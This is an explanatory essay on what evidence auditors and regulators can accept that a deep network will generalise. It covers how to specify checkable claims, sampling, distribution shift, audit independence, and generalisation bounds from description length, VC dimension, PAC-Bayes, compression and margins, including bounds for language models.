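# Evidence that a deep network will generalise: what auditors and regulators can accept

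## What a claim of generalisation says and who checks it

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on cases that were not in its training data. A deep network is a model made of many layers of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a collection of examples come close to the right answers. The developer already has the right answers for those examples, but a factory or a hospital buys the network for cases still to come, and it needs reason to believe that the network will do as well on them as it did in development. The available evidence includes mathematical guarantees computed from the training data, tests on fresh cases, tests under changed conditions and records from use.

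An inspector can look in the code of ordinary software for a reason to expect it to work on untested inputs. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that this does not work for deep networks. Small changes in the settings or starting weights can make training produce a very different network, and a network may fail on an input that lies among three or four it handles correctly. Any useful measure of quality therefore has to be statistical, based on counting successes and failures in randomly drawn cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds that a single wrong answer does not show a network to be defective, since a customer may be content with one error in 10,000 cases.

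### The five parts of a checkable claim

"Our network reliably finds paint scratches on metal parts." A developer could say this of almost any inspection network, and no test could prove it wrong. The example comes from a white paper of the Austrian inspection and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. In it, a network sorts photographs of painted parts into faulty and intact, and the parts come from a machine A that runs at several sites in Austria. With a version number and percentages added for illustration, a checkable form of the claim would be:

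> Version 4.1 of the network, with the cameras and software now installed on machine A, misclassifies at most 2% of the parts that machine A produces at its Austrian sites. The evidence must support this limit with 95% confidence.

A claim of generalisation has five parts: the exact system, the target population (the cases the claim covers, with their frequencies), the error measure, the threshold and the confidence level. Nessler and colleagues ask for much the same: a definition of the application domain from which one can draw random cases, minimum performance requirements, and a valid statistical test of those requirements. The five-part list divides their requirements slightly further and adds the identity of the system.

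Each part matters because a developer who leaves it unspecified can meet the claim too easily. The first part is the system. Evidence applies to one set of weights in one set-up, and retraining produces a different network, although Nessler and colleagues note that such networks often end up with similar overall performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the most capable general-purpose systems, whose developers change models and surrounding software so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

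The error measure is easy to get wrong. A limit such as "misclassifies at most 2% of parts" counts a missed scratch and a false alarm alike. If one part in a hundred is scratched, a network that labels every part intact is wrong on only 1% of parts, so it meets the limit but finds no scratches. One mistake that Schweighofer and colleagues have seen in audits is that developers report accuracy but leave out precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real faults that the network finds). A buyer who fears missed scratches should add a second limit, on the share of scratched parts that the network passes as intact.

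Nessler and colleagues want the threshold to come from a risk analysis of the particular use. It also has to be written down before the test, or the developer can declare whatever figure the test produced to be good enough. The confidence level is a property of the procedure that produces the limit. At 95%, if auditors drew many separate samples and applied the same procedure to each, at least 95% of the resulting limits would be correct.

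### True error, training error and the gap between them

Write $x$ for the photograph of a part, $y$ for the correct answer (faulty or intact) and $f$ for the network, so that $f(x)$ is the network's answer. The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $D$ stand for the target population. The true error is the average loss over all of it:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

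Nobody can compute this number, because that would take every part the machine will ever make, each with a correct label. The training error is the average over the $n$ examples in the training set $S$, and anyone who holds those examples can compute it:

$$\hat R_S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, $R(f)-\hat R_S(f)$. A large network can fit its training examples so closely that $\hat R_S(f)=0$. If it then errs on 3% of new parts, the gap is three percentage points, which no one could have predicted from the training error. Theorists often use other names for these errors. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) uses "population risk" for the true error and "empirical risk" for the training error.

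The usual way to estimate the true error is to hold back some labelled cases. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes dividing the data into three sets. Developers train the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and measure final performance on the test set. Only the test set counts as held out, because developers use the validation set to decide which network to keep. The average loss on a properly held-out set is an unbiased estimate of $R(f)$, meaning that over repeated samples it is on average neither too high nor too low. The training error is not an unbiased estimate, because training selects $f$ to make that error small.

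All this rests on the assumption of an independent random sample, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"): every test case comes from the same population $D$, and each draw is separate from the others. Fifty photographs of one part are nowhere near fifty independent cases. Nessler and colleagues also insist that no information about the test cases may reach the training process, whether through the data or through what the engineers happen to know, and they want the cases drawn after training has finished. Under these conditions a statistical test turns the result into an upper limit $U$ on the true error that satisfies

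$$P\big(R(f)\le U\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With $\delta=0.05$, the scratch claim passes if $U$ is at most 0.02.

### Why the sampling strategy belongs in the claim

The target population is defined partly by how often each kind of case occurs, and developers tend to leave these frequencies out. In Schweighofer and colleagues' example, 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the auditor measures an accuracy of 80%. The meaning of that figure depends on how the parts were sampled.

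If the auditor drew the sample at random from all production, it is also about 80% blue. An accuracy of 80% then means that the network has an 80% chance of being right about a part picked at random from the line. But a network that is right on every blue part and wrong on every red one would also score about 80%. If the auditor drew equal numbers of each colour, a network with 80% accuracy must be right on at least 60% of the red parts, even if it is right on every blue one.

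A network can also score higher on the random sample. One that is right on all blue parts and 60% of red ones scores 80% on the balanced sample and 92% on the random one. Both figures are accurate, but a developer who can choose between them after seeing the results will probably report the higher one.

Wiesbrock gives a similar example of a network that tells dogs from cats and is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy; another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Accuracy would be 90.7% at the ratio Wiesbrock gives for Germany, about 3 dogs to 4 cats. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the results for each animal by its real share, but only if they knew that share.

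The right way to sample the painted parts depends on what the user of the claim needs to know. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that equal numbers may give red parts far too much weight if red is very rare in production. A factory that wants to know how many wrong verdicts to expect per shift needs the random draw. A customer who buys only red parts needs a separate limit for red. The scratch claim above is about all parts that machine A produces, so its sample should be a simple random draw from all those parts, and the claim should include this requirement.

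Schweighofer and colleagues turn this into a three-part document called a Stochastic Application Domain Definition. It describes how cases arise in use (machine A, at these sites), the technical requirements for the input (sizes and colours of parts, camera resolution), and the procedure for drawing independent cases, in enough detail that a third party could repeat the test. Engineers have an older term for roughly the first two parts, the "operational design domain", which *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) explains as the range of inputs on which an application should work. For example, if a chatbot is meant to help with broken internet connections, a cake recipe typed into it is outside its domain. Such a domain defines which cases count but not how often each occurs, so Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to these descriptions.

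Because the definition is still a text, two careful readers may understand it slightly differently. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and borrow a standard from product liability law, which goes by the understanding of an average informed user. That seems workable for painted parts, but it is much harder to see what the sampling procedure would be for a general-purpose chatbot, because users can ask it anything.

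### Three claims that developers run together

"It generalises" can mean that the network will perform as well on new cases from the population the developer sampled. It can also mean that the network will still work when the population changes, or that it will never make some rare and severe mistake. A developer may have good evidence for one claim and none for the others.

For a claim about new cases from the same population, the natural evidence is a random sample, and a larger sample can support a tighter limit. One failure in the sample does not refute the claim, as Wiesbrock says, because the claim is about an average.

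A changed population $D'$ has its own true error, and without some assumption about how $D'$ relates to $D$, no amount of data from $D$ can bound that error. Nessler and colleagues give the example of a knife developed for vegetables in private European kitchens, which would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen or in a private household in China. Adel and colleagues describe a network that learns to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans of people in one region of the world and may need adjustment before doctors use it in another. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found systems that developers had trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell across Europe. If the maker of the scratch detector wants to install it on a machine in Spain, under different lamps and with a green paint in the range, the Austrian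 test is at best weak evidence, and someone has to collect parts in Spain for a new test.

Random sampling can miss rare, severe failures for a different reason. Suppose that one part in 10,000 has a scratch down to bare steel in a place where rust would be dangerous, and that the network misses every one. These misses add only 0.01 percentage points to its true error, so the 2% claim can still be true. A random test of 10,000 parts would contain one such part on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it would contain none. An auditor who cares about this failure has to test scratched parts chosen or made for the purpose, or examine long records from operation. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions if they adjust the performance figures to match and can justify the method mathematically. If the developer claims that the network never misses a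 scratch of this kind, a single miss is enough to refute the claim.

### Who checks, and what they may see

In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer assesses the developer's claim. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. The scratch claim mainly needs verification, but an auditor should also ask whether it was the right claim to make. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes both questions in its list for an audit: whether the system performs as claimed, and whether it is fit for the setting in which people will use it.

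*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible auditors by their tie to the developer. They can be the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, or outsiders with no such tie, such as public bodies, auditors whom a public body appoints, and academics. The paper also divides an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence, and different bodies can take different steps. For instance, a public laboratory might draw the test parts while a private firm runs them through the network.

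What these people may see varies a great deal:

- With outputs only ("black-box" access), the auditor submits photographs and reads the verdicts. That is enough to run a fresh test.
- With the weights ("white-box" access), the auditor can examine the network itself and recompute a mathematical guarantee that depends on them. "Grey-box" access lies somewhere between the two.
- The training data allow a search for test cases that also occur in training, and a check of the training error.
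- Development records show how many networks the developer tried, and who had looked at the test set by then.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading general-purpose systems had only black-box access, which leaves them unable to check many of the developer's claims. The four levels of assurance they propose reflect this, ranging from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that could rule out material deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

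Self-assessment has advantages, since the developer's staff have all the access they need, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. But the developer gains from a favourable result and makes most of the choices that shape it, including the population, the sampling strategy, the error measure and when to stop testing. These choices can produce a flattering figure without any dishonesty, as the 92% and the 80% for the same network show. One commenter quoted by NTIA calls it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software.

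Paying an outsider does not remove the problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification. Stein and colleagues cite research which found that private auditors do poor work when they share the interests of the firms they audit. They conclude from nine American auditing regimes that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, and that private firms under public oversight can handle most black-box testing. They did not measure how well any of the regimes worked, so their informed argument about who should run which tests does not show that this division produces better audits.

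### Explaining learning and certifying a network

Developers sometimes offer theory in place of a test, so an auditor needs to distinguish the two purposes for which researchers have wanted generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the true error, computed from data, that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. One purpose is to explain why learning works at all, in particular why networks with far more weights than training examples do not simply memorise. The other is to certify one finished network by putting a trustworthy number on its error. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) makes this distinction when it sets aside the history of generalisation theory and considers only numerical certificates that one can compute for a fixed trained network.

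A method that helps explain why networks generalise may not certify how well a particular network will, and vice versa. A formula may correctly predict that a certain kind of network generalises better than another and still give an error limit above 100%. Such a formula could interest a theorist, but it certifies nothing. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call the limits that a held-out test yields for i.i.d. data "perfectly valid", yet a good test result does not explain why the network learned.

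Picard-Weibel and colleagues also show how easily the two purposes are confused. They study PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare the outcome of training with a reference distribution over networks, the "prior". To get tight bounds for deep networks, researchers commonly use part of the data to build the prior and the rest to compute the bound. They observe that the result is usually close to what one would get by training on the first part and testing on the second, which makes the theory "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". They doubt that such a bound explains much about learning, but an auditor can still use it if it is valid and low enough for the claim.

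The auditor has to ask which network the number applies to. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution and do not certify the single set of weights that training produces. The factory with machine A runs one such set of weights, version 4.1, on every part.

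## Guarantees computed from the training data: how they work

This kind of guarantee adds a correction to the training error, which the developer already has. The sum is an upper limit on the true error, and computing it requires no additional labelled data. Finding the correction is difficult because it must account for how training selected the network.

### Why the training error needs a correction

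Suppose that half of a machine's parts are scratched, and that a million networks give verdicts unrelated to scratches. Each network has a true error of 50%, and its chance of being right on all 20 labelled training photographs is 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. But if the networks' verdicts are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one network gets all 20 right. If one does, a training program that selects the network with the lowest training error will return a network with a training error of zero and a true error of 50%.

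Even if the photographs are a good random sample, a network's error on them can understate its error on new ones when the same photographs were used to pick the best of a million candidates. The correction for this must grow with the choice of networks, but it can shrink as the number of examples increases. The bounds below differ mainly in how they measure how much choice there was during training.

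### A bound from description length

Take first a network $f$ that someone fixed before seeing the $n$ training examples. Its training error is the average of $n$ independent results, each 0 or 1, and that average varies around $R(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, limits the chance that the average comes out too low by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P\big(R(f)-\hat R_S(f)>\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

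Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a correction of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the correction is 0.0055, about half a percentage point.

A deep network depends on its training data, so the limit has to hold for every network that training might return. The union bound makes this possible, because the chance that at least one limit fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing. If each network's limit has its own small chance of failing, and these chances add up to at most $\delta$, then all the limits hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

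Description length is one way to share out the allowances. Fix a code in advance, meaning a rule by which a program rebuilds a network from a string of bits, and write $C(f)$ for the number of bits that network $f$ needs. If no network's string is the beginning of another's, the sum of $2^{-C(f)}$ over all networks is at most 1, so network $f$ can have the allowance $\delta\,2^{-C(f)}$. Putting this in place of $\delta$ in the correction for a fixed network gives

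$$R(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{C(f)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every network in the code at once, so it holds for the network that training produced, whatever the training method.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states the bound for any "prior" weighting $P(f)$ of the networks, with $\ln(1/P(f))$ in place of $C(f)\ln 2$. If a finite number of networks all have equal weight, this becomes the textbook bound based on the number of networks, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. The bound holds even if the weighting is inaccurate, provided that someone chose it before seeing the data. A poor choice only makes the correction larger.

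Wilson's procedure is to train the network by any method, measure its training error and the size of its stored file in bits, and put both into the formula. Ordinary files don't satisfy the condition that no file be the beginning of another, so Wilson adds a small term, $2\ln C$, to the numerator.

### What the formula gives for a million weights

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to describe. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ the correction is

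$$\sqrt{\frac{32{,}000{,}000\times 0.693+3.0}{100{,}000}}\approx 14.9$$

The network's error rate is therefore at most about 1,490%. This bound is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Although the network is tiny by modern standards, the developer would need about 1.1 billion examples to reduce the correction to 0.10.

One can also fix the correction and calculate how long the description can be. For a correction of 0.10 with 50,000 examples, the numerator can be at most $2\times 50{,}000\times 0.10^2=1{,}000$. This limits the description to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, which is enough to store 45 of the million weights.

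The square root makes the bound needlessly pessimistic when the training error is near zero, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, observe of the PAC-Bayes version described below. A network whose true error exceeds $\varepsilon$ has a chance of less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of being right on all $n$ examples. The same union bound then gives, for any network with no training errors at all,

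$$R(f)\le\frac{C(f)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

A 180-byte network that makes no mistakes on 50,000 parts would have a certified error of at most 2%, the limit the scratch claim requires. For the million-weight file, even the better formula gives a bound of 444, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### The VC dimension of an architecture

An older approach measures everything an architecture could compute with any setting of its weights, rather than assessing individual networks. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the architecture can produce every possible assignment of two labels. An architecture that can do this for a million photographs can memorise any labels given to them, right or wrong.

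EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, prints the bound in this form, with $d$ for the VC dimension and $G$ for the size of the generalisation gap:

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a dimension of one million and $\delta=0.05$, bounding the gap at 0.05 requires about 3.5 billion examples. With only 50,000 examples, the formula has no real value, because $\ln(2n/d)$ is negative and the expression under the root is below zero. An auditor should treat a submission that relies on the formula in this case as providing no guarantee.

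According to Dziugaite and Roy, the VC dimension of a real network is usually at least as large as its number of weights. For seven small networks that they trained on 55,000 images or fewer, the best known upper limits on the dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million. But the number of weights is not always a reliable estimate of the dimension. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recall a family of sine curves with one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension.

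This bound covers every network that the architecture can express, including the worst. An auditor can therefore use it without knowing how training went, but covering them all is also why the bound is so large. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too high for large models without an unreasonable amount of training data.

### PAC-Bayes and the randomised network

The file-size calculation counts all 32 bits of every weight, although the last several bits often don't affect any verdict. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid much of this overcounting. They use two probability distributions over weight settings, a prior $P$ that is fixed without using the data and a posterior $Q$ that training may choose freely. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* that Bayes' rule need not connect the two,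 despite their names.

A standard version, which Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state for any bounded loss, reads as follows for error rates:

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}R(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$ over networks drawn from $Q$. It is zero when training leaves $Q$ equal to the prior $P$, and it grows as training shifts probability to networks that were unlikely under $P$.

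Both sides of the inequality are averages over networks drawn from $Q$, so the guarantee applies to a randomised network that draws new weights from $Q$ for each case. In *On Generalisation and Learning*, Guedj (2024) describes this as a shift from asking whether particular networks perform well to asking whether there are distributions over networks that do.

The randomness is needed because the usual prior for a deep network is a bell curve over each weight, which gives zero probability to any single exact value. If $Q$ put all its probability on one network, the divergence would be infinite. Spreading $Q$ over a region makes it finite, and the wider the region in which the network still works, the smaller the divergence can be. For a network $f$ from a code, $Q$ can put all its probability on $f$. The divergence is then $\ln(1/P(f))$, and the bound is nearly the description-length bound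 again.

The penalty for diverging from the prior can still be large. With 50,000 examples and a permitted correction of 0.10, the divergence can be at most about 990. Across a million weights, that averages roughly 0.001 each, which is about the divergence produced by narrowing a weight's bell curve by 3%. The bound is therefore useful only if training can leave nearly all weights close to their prior distributions.

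A developer can reduce the divergence by building the prior from part of the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues then train the posterior on all the data but compute the certificate only on the part not used to build the prior, so $n$ in the formula is the size of that part.

### Compressing the weights or the examples

Compression makes the description-length bound usable for larger networks if the compressed network still makes few training errors. Storing the weights at lower precision, or training only a few combinations of them, reduces $C$ and therefore the correction, however many weights the original network had. The certificate covers the network rebuilt from the compressed file, whose outputs may differ from the original's.

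Sample compression takes another route. Suppose that a learning procedure, given only $k$ of the $n$ examples, returns exactly the same network that it returned from all of them. The other $n-k$ examples then had no influence on the network beyond the choice of which $k$ to keep, so they work almost like fresh cases. The bound that Bazinet and colleagues quote charges for that choice:

$$R(f)\le\hat R_{\text{rest}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-k)}\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n-k}}{P_n(k)\,\delta}},\qquad P_n(k)=\frac{6}{\pi^2(k+1)^2\binom nk}$$

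Here $\hat R_{\text{rest}}$ is the error on the examples left out. If 100 examples out of 50,000 are enough, the correction is about 0.086. The guarantee covers a single network with fixed weights, but the developer has to prove that the training procedure has this property, which ordinary training lacks. Pick-To-Learn is designed to have it.

### Norms and margins

A network's verdict comes from scores, one for each class. The margin on an example is the score of the right class minus the highest other score. Norm and margin bounds rest on the idea that a network with large margins and small weights has had little freedom to fit accidents in the data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a well-known one in 2017, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a further factor that depends on the layers, its main term is

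$$\frac{B\,\prod_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the inputs, $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the most by which layer $l$ can stretch whatever enters it, and $\gamma$ is a chosen margin. Any training example with a margin below $\gamma$ counts as an error.

This bound has the advantage of applying to the trained network itself, with no compression and no random weights, but the product in it can make it very large. If each of ten layers can stretch its input threefold, the product is about 59,000, and with $B=\gamma$ and 50,000 examples the main term alone is 264. Dziugaite and Roy tried the best bounds of this family that they knew on networks trained in the ordinary way and found them vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues add that several cannot be computed, because they contain universal constants whose values nobody can work out.

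### What experiments and proofs have ruled out

Much of the present debate goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but its accuracy on test photographs was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 85.75% on the test photographs. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

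The two CIFAR-10 runs share an architecture, a training method and a number of examples, but their gaps are about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true labels. Any correction computed from those three things alone must be at least about 90 points to cover both gaps, which makes it useless for the run with true labels. This rules out the VC dimension as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues also reject Rademacher complexity, which measures how well an architecture can fit random labels on the given inputs, and uniform stability, which measures how much one example can alter the result of training.

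The random-label experiment does not rule out corrections that depend on the trained weights. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes carry about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all almost certainly needs a description about that long. The description-length bound then gives a correction of 1.07, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. This is the right result for a network that has only memorised its labels. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description, which would give it a smaller correction.

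Dziugaite and Roy were, as far as they knew, the first to compute error bounds below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples. They used the handwritten digits in MNIST and classified each one only as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. After ordinary training on 55,000 images, they put a bell curve around each trained weight and centred the prior on the random initial weights. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the curves to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible.

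For six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the bounds on the randomised networks' error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, at 96.5% confidence. The same randomised networks misclassified about 3% of held-out images. A network that had learned random labels got a bound of 135%. The lowest bound also depended on a sharper version of the formula, which compares the two error rates using the KL divergence between them. The square-root version would have given about 24% instead of 16%.

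These results showed that a bound can be non-vacuous even when weights outnumber examples, but they did not certify the networks that ordinary training had produced. If the average error over $Q$ is at most 16%, then at most half of the networks drawn from $Q$ can have a true error above 32%, but the network at the centre of $Q$ could be among them. A limit of 16%, for a network that errs on 3% of cases, would also be too high to support a claim with a threshold of 2%, or even 10%.

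In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter challenged the use of uniform convergence, which limits the gap for every network in some set at once, as the VC and norm bounds do. They constructed learning problems in which gradient descent, the usual training method, finds networks with a small true error, but any uniform convergence bound is close to 100%, even if the set contains only networks that training returns. They also found that some norm bounds grew as they added training data, when a useful bound should shrink. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the work for the finding that norm and margin bounds are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly. The proof concerns constructed problems, and it does not rule out bounds on a randomised or compressed version of the network.

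A bound with a useless value could still rank networks correctly and so help a developer choose between them. Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020). They trained more than 10,000 image networks with systematically varied settings and compared over 40 complexity measures with the observed generalisation gaps. Several norm measures did badly. Bazinet and colleagues cite the study for cases in which such measures were negatively correlated with generalisation, meaning that networks with better scores tended to generalise worse. Measures related to PAC-Bayes did better. These results are evidence only about rankings, and only on the image datasets in the study.

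*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when networks are large enough to fit any labels, no bound computed only from the training set and the finished network can be close to the true error for all populations and all training methods. Roughly, this is because the same training set and network could have come from a population where the network is right on other examples or from one where it is wrong on them, and a valid bound has to allow for both. Taking the training method into account helps only to a point, because if the method learns certain kinds of population well, the bound must still be loose for some others. The result does not invalidate any correctly proved bound, and a bound can still be tight on the particular problem an auditor is examining.

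### Whether compression explains anything

Wilson replies to Zhang and colleagues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He reproduces the puzzling behaviour with much simpler models. For example, a polynomial of order 150, with larger penalties on higher powers, can fit pure noise perfectly and still give a sensible curve when the data have structure. He argues that a network can be arbitrarily flexible and still generalise if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. The description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds fit this view because they depend on the complexity of the solution found, and unused flexibility does not loosen them.

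Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves out the main step. A description is short only relative to a code, and the same network can have a long description under a different code. The bounds are tight only if networks that fit the data compress under the chosen prior, and the theorem doesn't explain why they should. Defenders point to how much structure real data has, but that is an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg and colleagues want an argument for it.

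They seem right that an explanation of deep learning needs this further argument, but a certificate does not. Once a developer has shown that a particular network can be encoded in a given number of bits, using a code that was public beforehand, the limit follows from the union bound, regardless of why the network compresses.

### What to check in a submitted bound

The auditor should first check that the developer fixed the code or prior before seeing the certifying data. Suppose a developer trains version 4.1 and afterwards adopts a code in which the single bit "0" stands for that version. With 50,000 examples, the description-length formula then gives a correction of 0.006, but the result is worthless because the data determined the code. Adjusting a prior after seeing the certifying data makes the result worthless for the same reason. The best evidence is a dated record of the code or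 prior, including the program that rebuilds the network. Anything in that program that depends on the data belongs in the bit count.

A developer may try several priors and report the best, provided the calculation corrects for the number tried. For ten equally weighted priors, the correction replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/10$, which adds only 2.3 to the numerator. Dziugaite and Roy made a similar correction when they chose the width of their prior from a fixed list. An auditor should ask how many priors the developer tried, because the stated confidence level is wrong without the correction.

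The training examples must be an independent random sample from the target population. This condition is hard to meet because developers often train on whatever data they can get. If an engineer added extra red parts to the scratch detector's training set to improve performance, the standard formulas do not apply without modification. Repeated photographs of one part and cropped or rotated copies do not count towards $n$.

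The loss must have a known upper limit. The error rate has one, but networks are usually trained on cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability given to the right answer approaches zero. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set a minimum probability and rescale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Without the rescaling, a minimum of one in 100,000 gives a loss range of about 11.5, and the correction grows by the same factor. A guarantee of low cross-entropy is still a different claim from a guarantee of a low error rate.

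The next question is which network the number covers.

| Bound | What it covers | What must not depend on the certifying data |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, model compression | The network rebuilt from the compressed file | The code and the rebuilding program |
| VC dimension | Every network the architecture can express | The architecture |
| PAC-Bayes | The average over networks drawn from the posterior | The prior |
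| Sample compression | The network rebuilt from the kept examples | The rebuilding procedure |
| Norm and margin | The trained network itself | The architecture, and the list of norms and margins allowed for |

If the factory runs a different network from the certified one, the developer can install the certified version instead or supply evidence that links the two. Bazinet and colleagues link them by measuring how often the two networks disagree on new, unlabelled inputs and adding an allowance for that disagreement.

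Finally, every term in the bound needs a numerical value. Theoretical papers often give a bound "up to constants" or "of order $\sqrt{d/n}$". This shows how the error falls with more data, but it cannot show that the error is below 2%. The submission should contain the training error, $n$, $\delta$, the description length or divergence, and the exact formula, so that an auditor with the weights and the training data can recompute the result.

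## How informative the guarantees are for large models

For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the description-length bound came to about 1,490%. Language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights, yet two papers published in 2024 gave bounds better than guessing for models with up to 70 billion weights. Since 2025, other researchers have computed bounds for image networks as trained, without compressing them or making their weights random. An auditor who is given one of these bounds needs to know which network it covers and what it averages over.

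### Whole documents as data points

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a guaranteed upper limit on the loss is vacuous if it is higher than that.

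Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for pre-trained language models. The tokens of a text depend on one another, so they are not an independent random sample. The researchers therefore treated each document as one data point, with its loss averaged over its tokens. The loss also has no upper limit, so they mixed a small share of uniform guessing over the vocabulary into every prediction. If that share is 1% and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the loss on a token cannot exceed about 21.6 bits. The guarantee applies to the model with this mixing included.

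The model also needed a very short description. The researchers used the design of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million weights. They trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens, using a restricted method they call SubLoRA. The weights start at random values that a short program can regenerate. Training adjusts only a list of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers, and fixed rules convert these numbers into changes to the weights. After training, each number takes one of 11 or 17 values, so the list fits in a small file.

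The resulting limit was 12.12 bits per token, against a measured loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text. The same design trained in the ordinary way had a held-out loss of only 4.35 bits, but its limit was 70.76 bits, far above the loss from random guessing. A loss of 4.35 bits means that the model typically gave the right token a chance of about 1 in 20, while a limit of 12.12 bits guarantees only about 1 in 4,450. The certified model mostly produced ungrammatical strings of common words, so nobody would deploy it.

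In the same document-level study, Lotfi and colleagues found slightly lower limits for larger models and concluded that larger models generalise better. The evidence for this is weak, because the limits ranged only from 11.95 to 12.12 bits across five models with 124 to 849 million weights, and the limits on how often a model's first guess is wrong did not improve steadily with size.

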